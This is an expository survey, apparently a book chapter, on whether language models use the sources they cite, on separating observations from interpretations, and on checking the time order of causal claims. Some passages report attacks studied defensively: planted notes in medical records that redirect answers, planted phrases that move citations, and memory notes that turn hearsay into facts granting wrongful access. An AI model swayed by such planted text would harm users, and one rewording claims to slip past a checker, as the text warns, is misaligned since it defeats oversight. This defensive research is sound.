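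Later work supports the weaker conclusion that matching words can draw a citation to the wrong document. For example, Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases that moved roughly one in seven citations in a small open model. The rates vary too much between models and set-ups for any of them to serve as a general estimate.

### Removing one source at a time

A removal test can check use more directly if it takes out one source at a time and measures the effect of each.

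Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that does this for every document in the input, cited or not. It runs the model once with all the documents and once without each of them, then calculates

- *a* = 1 − (words that both answers share ÷ distinct words in the two combined);
- *c* = 1 − (citations that both answers share ÷ distinct citations in the two combined);
- influence = 0.8 × *a* + 0.2 × *c*.

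Each document then gets one of four labels.

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | used | hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | uncited but influential | low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a misleading name, since the document exists and may well support the claim.

Suppose a model writes that the 11:58 change slowed the orders and cites R1 and R6. Without R1, it gives the same answer but cites only R6. The wording is unchanged, so *a* is 0, and one of the two citations remains, so *c* is 0.5. The influence of R1 is therefore 0.1, which suggests that R1 hardly mattered. But R6 also reports the change, so the model may have relied on R1 when it was available and found the same fact in R6 when it wasn't.

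If two sources state the same fact, removing one at a time can make both look unused. Removing several at once would avoid this, but six records give 15 pairs to test and 63 combinations in all. Faizan and Alharthi mention ContextCite, which needs less computation. It repeatedly removes random groups of passages and fits a simple formula to estimate how much each passage contributed. Ma and colleagues met the same problem when they built their test. They hid one piece of evidence at a time to find the crucial ones, and dropped any question for which no single piece was crucial.

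If a model knows a fact from training, it may give the same answer after every document is removed, whether or not it used the documents the first time. A second copy of a document has the same effect. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their criteria for a faithful citation. A citation can still count as faithful if the model gives the same answer after somebody alters the cited document, provided the model now relies on other evidence or on memory.

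Altering a record can sometimes show more than removing it. If somebody changes the time in R1 to 11:57 and leaves R6 unchanged, the time in the answer suggests which record the model used for it. This works only for details that the model repeats, and the contradiction between the records may affect the answer.

ProvenAI's published results give little evidence about whether the model used the documents it cited. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal step for this run because it needs 11 answers per question instead of one. They tested the system on 7,405 questions that each need two Wikipedia articles, with ten retrieved documents per question. The model, which has only 3 billion parameters, answered 53.5 percent correctly, and its citations matched the right article titles with an average F1 score of 71.6 percent.

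The evidence on influence therefore comes from a single worked example. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right articles. The removal step labelled one of those articles as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also labelled seven uncited documents as influential and one as having low influence.

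Faizan and Alharthi propose that articles about other American filmmakers had reinforced the answer. The scores suggest instead that the model reworded its answer almost completely whichever document was missing. The ten documents had an average influence of 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, so even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. The labels also depend on a threshold, which the system normally sets at the median score for each question, so a document can count as weak just because the others scored slightly higher.

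A better measure would compare the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the document. Suppose the model's preferred word has a probability of 90 percent with the document and 60 percent without it. The document had an effect, but the model writes the same word both times, so comparing the finished texts would miss it. Faizan and Alharthi describe comparing probabilities as their ideal, but their software didn't provide them. They also warn that a low score doesn't prove that a document had no effect.

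### Citation decisions inside a small model

With an open model, researchers can examine the internal computation that produces a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (Heuss also worked on the Command R+ experiment.) They gave the model each simple question twice, with a different short document each time. One document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other was an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

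They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. If copying the values of one component makes the model cite an irrelevant document, that component helps to produce citations. After the answer, the model chooses between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. Let *d* be its raw score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. The effect of a patch is

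(*d* patched − *d* irrelevant) ÷ (*d* relevant − *d* irrelevant).

If *d* is 3 with the relevant document, −3 with the irrelevant one and 0 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the tendency to cite.

No single component determined whether the model cited a source. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60 percent of its tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. Several conditions apparently have to hold at once for the model to cite, so citations are easier to prevent than to trigger.

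One of the early conditions was that the name "Uganda" appeared in the document and again in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal values for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values seem to record that the name has already appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that a shortcut that runs alongside the writing of the answer may determine whether the model cites.

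They tested the components by strengthening and weakening them. Amplifying them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the relevant components by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 citations the model should not have made. On questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The components evidently matter there too, but they are far from enough to get the citations right.

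The experiment doesn't establish that the model only matches names. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't rule out that the answer and the citation share much of their computation.

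This result fits the experiments with planted phrases, in which matching words also made citations more likely. But it comes from one small model and one-sentence documents, and larger models may behave differently.

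## Separating observations from interpretations

An answer can have a good citation for every sentence and still claim too much. "Order response times tripled at 12:17" is an *observation*, a statement that repeats what the evidence records. "Someone set the cache's memory limit too low" is an *interpretation*, a statement that goes beyond the record. R1 shows that the limit changed, but not whether it was raised or lowered. Causes, motives and diagnoses are interpretations, and people who ask for an explanation usually want an interpretation. An interpretation that is stronger than the evidence justifies is an *overreach*.

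Several professions record observations separately from interpretations. Radiologists report their findings first and then an impression, which contains the diagnosis. Doctors' notes often follow the SOAP format, which puts what the patient reports and what the doctor measures before the assessment and the plan. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, use the same division to protect medical AI systems from planted text. Accident reports have a factual part and a part that explains the accident, and *Before the Action* (2026) uses that split to test models. The factual part must be able to support each hypothesis in the test without the investigators' analysis.

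### Four steps

A prompt can ask a model for an answer in four parts:

1. what the records show, with a time and a source for each statement;
2. what is missing;
3. each interpretation by itself, with the observations it rests on and any that count against it;
4. what would decide between rival interpretations.

The observations are the easiest part to check because every entry has to match a record, but they can still include unsupported statements. Radiology reports often describe findings as "unchanged" since an earlier scan. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that models trained on such reports without the patients' histories wrote these comparisons even for patients with no earlier scans.

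The second part guards against treating a gap in the records as evidence that nothing happened. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a training set-up in which one model lists what a chest X-ray shows and another judges claims against that list. Before the judging, a program marks as absent every finding the first model didn't mention. Similarly, the web shop's records contain no mention of a background save before 12:20, but that doesn't prove there wasn't one.

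Most interpretations also need some general knowledge, for example that a full cache can slow a shop down. It helps to state that knowledge as an assumption. The security analysts who took part in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) wanted reports to state their assumptions, hypotheses and interim judgments, as well as the evidence examined.

Evidence that fits two rival interpretations equally well gives no reason to prefer either, however much of it there is. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that compares each piece of evidence with two opposing judgments. In its example, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. Much of the evidence described conditions that both judgments assume.

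Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability if B is true).

Suppose nobody had run the replay test at the web shop, and the two possible causes were the change to the memory limit and a sudden rush of customers. If the memory alarm had a 0.8 probability of going off in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alarm doesn't change the odds. The number of orders per minute would be more useful. If the probability of a steady order rate is 0.9 if the change was the cause and 0.1 if a rush was, seeing a steady rate multiplies the odds in favour of the change by nine.

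### The incident in four parts

With all six records, a model could explain the slow orders as follows. It starts with the observations.

| | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | At 11:58, a deployment changed the cache's memory limit. | R1 |
| O2 | At 12:15, the cache server raised a memory alarm. | R2 |
| O3 | At 12:17, order response times tripled. | R3 |
| O4 | At 12:20, a background save started on the cache server. | R4 |
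| O5 | At 12:31, an engineer wrote in chat that the save was to blame. The message reports no test. | R5 |
| O6 | At 09:00 the next day, a review reported a replay test in which the 11:58 change filled the memory and slowed orders. | R6 |

The records do not contain:

- the old and new memory limits;
- the server's memory use between 11:58 and 12:15;
- order response times after 12:17;
- a full list of background saves that day.

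Two interpretations need an entry.

| | Interpretation | Rests on | Against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | The 11:58 change filled the memory and slowed the orders. | O1, O2, O3, O6 | nothing in the records | well supported |
| I2 | The 12:20 save slowed the orders (the engineer's view). | no observation apart from the opinion in O5 | O3 and O4: orders were slow before the save began | ruled out |

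Two further pieces of evidence would help:

- A replay of the same traffic with the old memory limit. If orders stay fast, I1 becomes stronger. If they slow down anyway, something else contributed.
- Response times after 12:20, which would show whether the save made an existing slowdown worse.

O5 needs the most care because the observation is only that the engineer wrote the message. The content of the message is an interpretation, so it appears again as I2.

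Sakib and colleagues apply a stricter rule to patient records: "A conclusion or recommendation remains an interpretation whoever holds or reports it". They also class a sentence that mixes observation and interpretation as an interpretation, which would take O5 off the list of observations. That makes sense for an automatic filter that mustn't let an opinion pass as evidence, but in an incident report it would hide the fact that somebody blamed the save.

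A program that summarises a record like R5 can also restate it as fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products that store notes from conversations for later use by a model. Every time, both turned a second-hand remark that Alice had been promoted into a flat statement that she was an administrator. Kwon then gave five models different versions of this false claim and had them decide on access requests. When the note stated the claim as fact, each model wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests, though this figure depends on the mix of requests. Adding "a user states" lowered it to 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but barely changed it for the other four.

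Stating that the claim was "recorded but never verified" reduced the rate to 1 percent or less in all five models. A separate label marking the note as unreconciled was less reliable, and in a similar test it made no difference to two of the models. One researcher constructed these cases, which are about access rights, so the results may not apply to incident reports. Still, they are a reason to put "The message reports no test" in O5 itself instead of relying on the engineer's name or a label beside it.

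### An audit of explanations of personal data

Language models can now use data from people's phones and fitness trackers to explain, for example, why somebody slept badly or moved less than usual. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations go beyond the data, using three datasets from American college students.

| Dataset | Students | Days to explain |
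|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | 229 |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 |
| CollegeExperience | 150 | 300 |

On each of these days, a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. The model received daily summaries for that day and the two days before, at one of three levels of evidence. The lowest level included only activity, sleep and mood. The middle level added signs of contact with others, such as phone use and conversation, and the highest added context such as location, the academic calendar or assignment deadlines.

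Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, explained every day at every level under two prompts. That makes 829 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 14,922 explanations. The *open* prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The *bounded* prompt asked the same question but added stricter instructions, including these:

- "Use ONLY the evidence listed in channel_evidence and the core metrics."
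- "Do NOT propose causes not traceable to the available data."
- "Treat null/absent channel values as MISSING", and not as evidence that nothing happened.
- Use hedged language when evidence is sparse or indirect, and "Do NOT assert causal certainty."
- "Clearly separate OBSERVATIONS (what the data shows) from INTERPRETATIONS (what it might mean)."
- "Do not cite causes that occur after the target day."

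The open prompt also included an instruction to separate observations from interpretations "where possible". The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of the stricter instructions and can't isolate the effect of the separation.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The table's last column shows the average share of "yes" answers in each group under the open prompt, across the three datasets.

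| Group | Does the explanation ... | Marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | name an unsupported cause; treat a coincidence as a cause; add a mechanism the data can't show? | 30–39% |
| Missing data | ignore a relevant gap; treat a gap as normal behaviour; assume context nobody supplied? | 2–4% |
| Confidence | present speculation as established; hedge too little; draw a broad conclusion about the person from a few days? | 23–26% |
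| Timing | put events in the wrong order; move evidence to the wrong time; blame a later event; give a cause and effect whose timing doesn't fit? | almost none |
| Diagnosis | infer an illness or condition; infer a state of mind; present the day as a serious problem? | 17–22% |

The *overreach score* is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes". It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The next table shows the average score under the open prompt, then under the bounded one, with the relative change in brackets.

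| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 (−45.8%) | 0.054 → 0.042 (−22.6%) | 0.090 → 0.060 (−33.5%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 (−12.6%) | 0.155 → 0.127 (−17.7%) | 0.137 → 0.128 (−5.9%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 (−62.5%) | 0.207 → 0.080 (−61.4%) | 0.200 → 0.082 (−59.2%) |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 (−41.7%) | 0.139 → 0.083 (−40.3%) | 0.142 → 0.090 (−36.6%) |

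On StudentLife, the average fell from 2.7 "yes" answers per explanation to 1.6. One invented cause can count under several questions, so these answers aren't all separate mistakes. When one student's mood score fell to 1 after scores of 3 and 2 on the preceding days, GPT-5-nano described the drop correctly and then offered explanations for it. The judge answered "yes" to seven questions, including those about unsupported causes, speculative mechanisms and overstated certainty.

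The bounded prompt helped GPT-5-nano far more than Qwen. In 5 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and level of evidence, the average score was higher with the bounded prompt. Two of these increases were small ones for Qwen that could be chance. The other three were for Llama, and the largest was 67 percent, but the scores were very low (it rose from 0.016 to 0.026).

One instruction in the bounded prompt is also looser than the scoring. It forbids a model to claim that X caused Y unless the data contain both. This still allows a causal claim based only on coincidence, which the scoring counts as overreach. In the incident, the data include both the save and the slowdown, so this rule alone would let a model claim that the save caused the slowdown. A better instruction would require an observation that connects the two, such as the replay test.

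Unsupported causes were the biggest problem in all three datasets, making up roughly two fifths of the "yes" answers under the open prompt. (A study of fault diagnosis, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), has its own error label for unsupported causal mechanisms.)

More evidence didn't reliably reduce overreach. Under the open prompt, the StudentLife average was 0.170 at the lowest evidence level and 0.168 at the highest. The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but mostly because of Llama. GPT-5-nano scored slightly worse at the highest level than at the lowest on every dataset, under both prompts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can supply material for a plausible story without showing that it is true. For example, a deadline in a student's calendar makes it easy to write about stress.

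Measurements can also be wrong. In one GLOBEM case, the data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day of supposedly poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for that student, then gave possible explanations. None of the 16 questions covers whether an explanation should have flagged the measurement as a possible error.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the study's authors independently scored 100 of the explanations. They agreed 75.0 percent of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and an average of 86.3 percent of the time on individual questions. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, with a correlation of 0.817. The agreement on individual questions is less impressive than it looks, because most answers are "no". Two people who each answered "yes" at random 15 percent of the time would still agree on about 75 percent of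 the answers.

These figures compare the two people with each other, so they don't show how well the judge agreed with either. According to its instructions, the judge also received the type of prompt with each explanation. If that made it more lenient towards bounded answers, the bounded prompt would look more effective than it is. Such leniency probably couldn't explain all of the overall fall for GPT-5-nano, but it could easily explain a 6 percent change for Qwen.

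The models made almost no timing errors, but this is weak evidence about how they treat later events. That is an inference from the study's design, not a finding of the paper. The data ended on the day to be explained, so a model normally had no later event to cite as a cause, though some StudentLife deadlines may be an exception. Daily summaries also hide much of the order of events within a day.

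### Why hedging is not support

Words such as "may" and "could" make a claim less confident, but they don't add evidence for it. Suppose a student moved less than usual and nothing in the data points to stress. Writing "The low activity may reflect stress" would still be an overreach, even though the sentence is hard to call false. Low activity may also reflect a cold, bad weather or a phone left at home, and naming only stress implies that the data favour it.

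One way to test a hedged claim is to replace the cause it names with another. If "may reflect a cold" fits the data just as well as "may reflect stress", the data don't support one cause over the other.

Zhu and colleagues found that the bounded prompt made explanations more cautious but didn't remove all the unsupported causes. One student had almost no activity on a day with 13.86 hours of sleep. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason for the low activity, then offered interpretations anyway, and the judge marked five questions. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it included suggested phrases such as "may suggest" and still required the model to explain the day.

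For a similar day, with very little activity and 11.65 hours of sleep, GPT-5-nano described the data, compared them with the previous days and named no cause. It scored 0. The score doesn't measure usefulness, so a model could also get 0 by just repeating the data.

In the web shop case, the claim "The save may have made the slowdown worse" goes beyond the evidence. The save could have affected orders after 12:20, but no record gives response times for that period. The claim "The 11:58 change may have caused the slowdown" is reasonable based on R1 to R5 alone, because the change affected the cache's memory limit and the cache server then raised a memory alarm just before orders slowed.

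How strictly to judge an interpretation depends on how much general knowledge a model may use. The judge in the audit could use none. It might reject even the fair hedge, because R1 to R5 don't show that a full cache slows orders. Sakib and colleagues accept an interpretation if the patient's findings and medical knowledge together support it. Their rule is harder to apply consistently, but a ban on general knowledge would rule out most diagnoses.

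Doctors and engineers must consider causes for which they don't yet have evidence. They can do this in the fourth part of the answer, as a question to investigate. For example, "Response times after 12:20 would show whether the save made things worse" raises the possibility without suggesting that the records support it.

### Trials of the format

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same model on the same tasks with and without separate output fields for observations and interpretations. Zhu and colleagues recommend separate fields but did not test them on their own.

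The closest result is from medicine and applies the separation to the text a model reads rather than the answer it writes. Sakib and colleagues planted false notes in the records of exam cases. Their defence uses a small model to label each sentence as an observation or an interpretation, and a larger one to check the interpretations against the observations alone. A planted note claiming expert consensus changed the answer to the attacker's choice in 10 percent of cases with this separation, compared with 33 to 40 percent when the larger model checked the note against the whole record, including the note itself.

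The separation can also lower accuracy, because a true note can't serve as evidence for itself either. On 50 of the hardest questions, each with a true note that pointed to the right answer, accuracy was 52 percent with the separation and 64 percent without it. The checker often removed true notes that it couldn't confirm. When the larger model instead used a simpler check, listing all the unsupported sentences in a record at once, it also flagged parts of the case description, and accuracy fell to 34 percent.

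Correct observations don't guarantee a correct conclusion. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) scored the two separately for models that interpret checks on computer code. In one condition, Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but the verdict right in only 32. In eight responses, it had the right facts but wrongly declined to give a verdict. Separate fields for observations and conclusions make this kind of error visible, but the result doesn't show whether they prevent it.

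Structuring the evidence beforehand may not help much by itself. In *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which covers reports on the operation of high-performance computers, converting raw evidence into typed records raised the accuracy of explanations only from 30.53 to 33.95 percent. No explanatory report passed with either form of evidence.

Some incident-review systems already separate observations from interpretations. *EviRCA* (2026) first extracts evidence from a system's measurements and puts it on cards. The language model then looks for the cause using the cards and a few fixed tools, without reading the raw data. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) gives several models the same neutral record of an incident and marks any link they add to the chain of events as inferred.

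In intelligence analysis, it is still an open question whether AI assistance improves decisions at all. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found no paper that measured whether it made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

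## Rejecting causes that come after the event

Once an answer lists the records behind each interpretation, a reader or a program can check the timing. Under the order rule, a cause must begin before its effect, so the 12:20 save can't have caused the slow orders at 12:17. Further evidence can't support that claim unless it shows that one of the times is wrong.

The rule can exclude a cause but can't confirm one. The memory alarm went off at 12:15, two minutes before orders slowed, but it was only a warning and didn't slow anything. Blaming it merely because it came first would be the *post hoc fallacy*. *Put the World Back* (2026) includes a checklist for auditing models' reasoning, which also requires the delay between cause and effect to fit a plausible mechanism. Nineteen minutes is a reasonable delay for a cache that gradually fills up, but not for an unplugged cable.

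*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* has one error label for unsupported causes and another for blaming an event that came after the effect. Separating them is useful because a program can find the second kind of error by comparing two times, but a person or a model judge has to decide whether the evidence supports a cause.

### The check step by step

1. Extract every causal claim from the answer and write it as a pair, one cause and one effect.
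2. Find out when each of the two began.
3. Attach the record that gives each time.
4. Compare the times.
5. Reject the claim if the cause began later, pass it if the cause began earlier, and flag it if the records can't settle the order.

Extraction is the hardest step to automate. Mirza (2016), in *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events*, compiled 96 causal verbs and 66 connecting words and phrases for a program that looks for causes in news articles. Some of them, such as "resulted from", put the effect first, so the program also needed a record of whether each verb puts the cause or the effect first. Even with a trained classifier, it found only 93 of the 318 causal links that people had marked. A current language model should do much better, but it is safer to have the model list its own causal claims as it writes the answer.

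Each link in a chain of causes must be checked. "The change filled the memory, which slowed the orders" contains two causal claims, and either could break the rule. The check must also use the times of the events, not the times of the documents that report them. The engineer's message shows that the save had begun by 12:31, but only R4 gives the time it started.

| Claim | Start of cause | Start of effect | Result |
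|---|---|---|---|
| The memory-limit change filled the memory. | 11:58 (R1) | 12:15 (R2) | pass |
| The full memory slowed the orders. | 12:15 (R2) | 12:17 (R3) | pass |
| The background save slowed the orders. | 12:20 (R4) | 12:17 (R3) | reject |
| The slow orders led an engineer to blame the save. | 12:17 (R3) | 12:31 (R5) | pass |

### When the times are uncertain

Clocks on different machines often disagree, and people remember times only roughly. The check can allow for this with a range for each event. Let the cause start between *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the effect between *e*₁ and *e*₂. Then:

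- reject the claim if *c*₁ is later than *e*₂;
- pass it if *c*₂ is earlier than *e*₁;
- flag it otherwise.

The check rejects a claim only if the earliest possible start of the cause is later than the latest possible start of the effect. Whether it rejects the claim that the save slowed the orders depends on how wrong the clocks may be.

| Possible error of each clock | Save began | Orders slowed | Result |
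|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12:20 | 12:17 | reject |
| 1 minute | 12:19 to 12:21 | 12:16 to 12:18 | reject |
| 4 minutes | 12:16 to 12:24 | 12:13 to 12:21 | flag |

The recorded times are three minutes apart, so the rejection holds as long as each clock is wrong by less than a minute and a half. The 11:58 change was recorded 19 minutes before the event and would still pass if each clock were wrong by up to nine minutes.

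Even when the order of two events is flagged as uncertain, one order may be more likely than the other. Suppose the two clocks' errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from four minutes slow to four minutes fast. The chance that the save actually began before the slowdown is then 25/128, or about 20 percent. The answer should still give the two times and explain why they don't establish which event came first.

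If both times come from the same clock, its error hardly matters, because it shifts both by the same amount. The cache server logged both the memory alarm and the start of the save, so the alarm came first even if that server's clock was wrong, as long as nobody reset it in between. The response times may come from another machine. If so, comparing the times that both machines logged for the same order would show how far apart their clocks are.

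Ranges also help with infrequent measurements. If the shop measured response times every five minutes and the 12:12 reading was normal, the slowdown began between 12:12 and 12:17. The save would still fail the check, but the check would flag an event at 12:14 instead of passing it. When documents disagree, as they did about whether Cloudflare's outage began at 11:20 or 11:28, the two times can be the ends of the range.

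### Where to enforce the rule

| Place | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | tells the model about the rule | the model may ignore it |
| Required fields for times | makes the model look up both times and show them | the model may enter a wrong time |
| A program that checks the answer | compares the times with the records every time | misses claims that nobody extracted, and the model may reword a claim to get it through |

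A prompt can include the rule as one instruction among several, as the stricter prompt in the audit of sensor data did. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) instead uses a separate prompt to have the model judge a possible cause by timing alone. The instructions begin "Check strict temporal ordering between cause and effect", and the model may answer only yes or no.

Some evidence supports checking the time order with a separate question. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on American court decisions. In an open-ended task, models sometimes made impossible claims, such as that a case from 1914 had overruled one from 1925, even when the years were part of the case names. When asked directly about an impossible pair, they easily noticed the contradiction. The direct question was also a simpler task, which may explain part of the improvement.

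Required fields make the times explicit. For each causal claim, the model must give the cause, its start time and the record that dates it, then the same for the effect. Someone who reads "cause: 12:20 (R4); effect: 12:17 (R3)" can see the error. But a model that has already concluded that the save was the cause could wrongly enter 12:21 for the slowdown.

A program can prevent this by looking up the times in the records itself. The labelling instructions in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* work in much the same way, since they require a comparison of the times a model cites with the times of the actual alerts. If a claim fails, the program sends the answer back with a message such as:

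> Claim 3 gives a cause that began at 12:20 (R4) for an effect that began at 12:17 (R3). Remove or correct the claim. You may answer that the records do not establish the cause.

Without the last sentence of the message, the model may replace the save with an earlier event, which will pass the order check even if it had nothing to do with the slowdown. The model could also change "slowed" to "coincided with", which leaves readers with the same impression. It therefore makes sense to check the repaired answer from the beginning, including its citations, and to pass it to a person after two or three failed attempts.

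No trial published since mid-2025 appears to have measured how an order check alone affects a model's answers. Comparing two recorded times hardly needs a trial. It would be more useful to measure how many causal claims the extraction misses, and whether repaired answers are better or just worded differently.

### When the text gives no times

Some documents give no times and show the order of events only through their wording. If a chat message reads "Orders were already crawling when the save kicked in", the word "already" shows that the slowdown began before the save.

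The order in which a text mentions events is a poor guide to the order in which they happened. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rewrote texts to mention the effect before the cause. Some models then did much worse at recognising causal relations, especially in texts without an explicit causal word such as "because".

Models can also contradict themselves about order, stating both that one event came before another and that it came after. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this with three requests:

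1. The model turns the question around. "Did they get married after they moved to Maine?" becomes "Did they get married before they moved to Maine?"
2. The model answers the new question.
3. The model answers the original question with the new question and answer in view, and weighs the two answers against each other.

One of their test sets, TempEvalQA-Bi, has 448 questions in pairs of opposites. *Inconsistency* is the share of pairs with at least one wrong answer, so lower is better. The table compares the method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

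| Model | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, with the opposite question | Inconsistency, step by step | Inconsistency, with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6% | 75.9% | 50.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.4% | 87.3% | 31.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.3% | 88.8% | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 93.8% | 17.4% | 8.0% |

For GPT-4o, faulty pairs fell from 39 to 18 out of 224. When the model reviewed its own answer instead, 25 faulty pairs remained. Kim and Hwang report single runs, so the difference between 25 and 18 could be chance. The measure also counts a pair as inconsistent if the model gets both questions wrong, even though those two answers don't contradict each other. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes to begin with.

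In a test with the smallest model, asking one opposite question worked better than asking three, five or seven. The method helped little or not at all when the text contained dates. On a set of questions about the order of stated times, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.3 percent with the method and 90.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning. For records with timestamps, comparing the times directly is better.

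If a model answers yes to both "Did the save begin before the orders slowed?" and "Did it begin after?", the program checking the order of events should flag the claim. Even a consistent answer is an interpretation of the wording, so the report should quote the words it is based on, such as "already".

Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, make order one of several separate questions about a pair of events:

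- *Order:* did the supposed cause come first?
- *Necessity:* would the effect have failed to happen without it?
- *Sufficiency:* was it enough to bring the effect about?

The model gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. The score for order is the probability that the cause came earlier, plus the probability that the two were simultaneous, minus the probability that the cause came later. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. This rule is slightly weaker than one that requires the cause to come first, because simultaneous events also raise the score. A formula combines the scores, allowing for possible overlap or conflict between them, and then adjusts the total using further questions, such as how strongly the events depend on each other.

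Across three sets of news and encyclopedia texts, precision was on average 9.3 points higher and the F1 score 6.2 points higher than with the next best method that needed no training. Leaving out the question about order lowered precision from 29.7 to 26.7 percent for events in the same sentence, and from 15.9 to 13.3 percent for events in different sentences. In these figures, a link counts as correct only if its direction is also right. The order question seems to help a little, but most of the links the system reported were still wrong according to the reference labels.

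Zeng and colleagues also tried a strict version that accepted a cause only if all the answers agreed. With DeepSeek-V3, on events in the same sentence, this version found 48.4 percent of the causal pairs, compared with 74.7 percent for the combined score, and its precision was also lower, at 43.7 percent compared with 47.1 percent. Rejecting a cause outright is reasonable when two reliable timestamps establish the order. When a model has to infer the order from the wording, flagging the cause is safer, because one wrong inference would eliminate a true cause.

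The reference labels are sometimes wrong as well. One article describes the remains of a warehouse smouldering on Tuesday morning after a fire reported at 3:33 a.m. The reference label lists the smouldering as the cause of the fire. Zeng and colleagues present this case as a success because their system's output matched the label. Two of the methods they compared it with identified the fire as the cause of the smouldering, which is surely right, but lost credit for the direction.

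### Deciding order and cause together

The rule can also be part of the program that extracts events from a text. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations*, use the example of a news report that mentions deaths first and then a car bomb. One classifier scores the possible orders of the two events and another scores the possible causal directions. The program then looks for the combination with the highest total score that satisfies three conditions:

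- If A caused B, then A came before B.
- If A came before B, then B came after A.
- The order must make sense across all events, so if A came before B and B before C, then A came before C.

The scores in this table are invented.

| Combination | Score for order | Score for cause | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths first; the explosion caused them | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | no |
| Explosion first; it caused the deaths | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes |
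| Deaths first; they caused the explosion | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |

Two separate programs would choose the impossible combination in the first row. The joint program chooses the one in the second row, because the strong score for the cause outweighs the weak preference about the order.

Ning and colleagues tested this using 20 CNN articles for training and five for testing. Given pairs of events known to be causally related, the joint program correctly identified the cause 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for the causal classifier alone. The F1 score for ordering events rose only from 69.7 to 71.1, partly because few events had causal links that could help. Both gains were statistically significant, but the test set was small.

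Mirza found a similar benefit from giving a causal classifier information about the order of events, which raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.62. The test set had only 26 causal links, so the gain is about two more correct links.

In the bomb example, the program revised the order of events to fit the likely cause. This is sensible for a news story without times, but it would be a mistake for the web shop. A program that rated the save as a very likely cause could wrongly place the slowdown after it. Where records give the times, the program should use them to set the order first, then revise only the causal claims.

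### Preparing for something that has not happened yet

When Ning and colleagues gave their program the correct order of all events, it identified the cause in 91.9 percent of causal links. In the other 8.1 percent, the annotators had marked a cause that came after its effect. One sentence describes a presenter preparing to host her first show. The annotators marked the hosting as the cause of the preparation, since she would have had nothing to prepare for without it.

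A presenter prepares for a show because of the earlier plan to host it. If the broadcaster cancelled the show at the last minute, the presenter would still have prepared, and a show that never happened can't have caused that. Similarly, share prices may fall before an expected rise in interest rates, even if the rise never comes.

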